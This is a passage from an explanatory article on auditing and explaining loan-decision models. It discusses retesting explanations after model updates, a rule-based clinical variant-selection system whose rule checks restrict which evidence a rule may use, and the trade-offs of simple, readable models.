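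The results apply only to the version of the model that the bank tested. After the weights changed in May, for example, letters that still listed debt first would be wrong, although officers would probably find them as plausible as before. The bank should therefore repeat the faithfulness test after every update. It can rerun the slower tests when the model starts using new features or the explanations change noticeably.

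### Checking the rules themselves

Much of this work is necessary because no one can read the model directly. An alternative is to make decisions with explicit rules and have software check the rules before anyone uses them. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for finding genetic variants that might cause disease. The system applies its rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matches a variant determines the outcome.

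The system selected 55 of the 5,628,753 variants in a standard dataset for closer attention. For one of these, the record shows 13 tests that did not apply, such as whether the variant was common in the population. The 14th test selected it because of its inheritance pattern. Because the record is the decision procedure itself, a reviewer can repeat each step and does not have to estimate which features mattered.

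The system also labels the evidence behind each rule by its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method of collection. Developers can then restrict which kinds of evidence a rule may use. For example, if a rule requires evidence about a particular variant and someone changes it to use a measure for the whole gene, the software rejects the rule before processing any cases. A bank could use the same approach to keep address data out of a rule about whether an applicant can afford the repayments. Feature attributions can reveal such a problem only after the model has used the data.

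These checks test whether a rule uses a permitted kind of evidence, but not whether the rule is medically right. For example, the system rejects variants found in at least 1% of the population, but the checks cannot show whether 1% is the right threshold. They also depend on people labelling the evidence correctly. The record stops at the first matching rule, so it doesn't show whether later rules would also lead to refusal. An applicant refused under a bank's third rule might fix that problem and then be refused under the seventh.

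Bouzinier and colleagues have demonstrated the method on benchmark data rather than in patient care, and they call it a proof of concept. They suggest that the method could also check rules extracted from a complex model. But someone would first have to show that the extracted rules are faithful, meaning that they describe the model accurately.

### Models that people can read

A bank can also use a model simple enough to understand without separate explanation software, such as our loan formula or a small decision tree. Bauer and colleagues note that such models make errors easier to find and decisions easier to justify.

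The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Bauer and colleagues argue that simple models can give similar scores to borrowers with very different risks, which particularly affects self-employed people and those with little credit history. A complex model might find other evidence that such a person will repay, but its refusals would be harder to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that the loss of accuracy is often small or absent when the data has meaningful features, as credit records usually do. A bank can settle this for its own customers by testing both kinds of model on the same new data. If the simple model does about as well, the bank has little reason to take on the extra work of auditing the complex one.

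Simple models can still be hard to interpret. A formula with 200 weighted features is difficult to follow, and when two features carry similar information, the weight of either one can be misleading. A reviewer can also read a weight correctly without knowing what the feature stands for. For example, a reviewer can see how much postcode changes the score, but needs data about the people who live in each postcode to find out whether it acts as a substitute for ethnicity.
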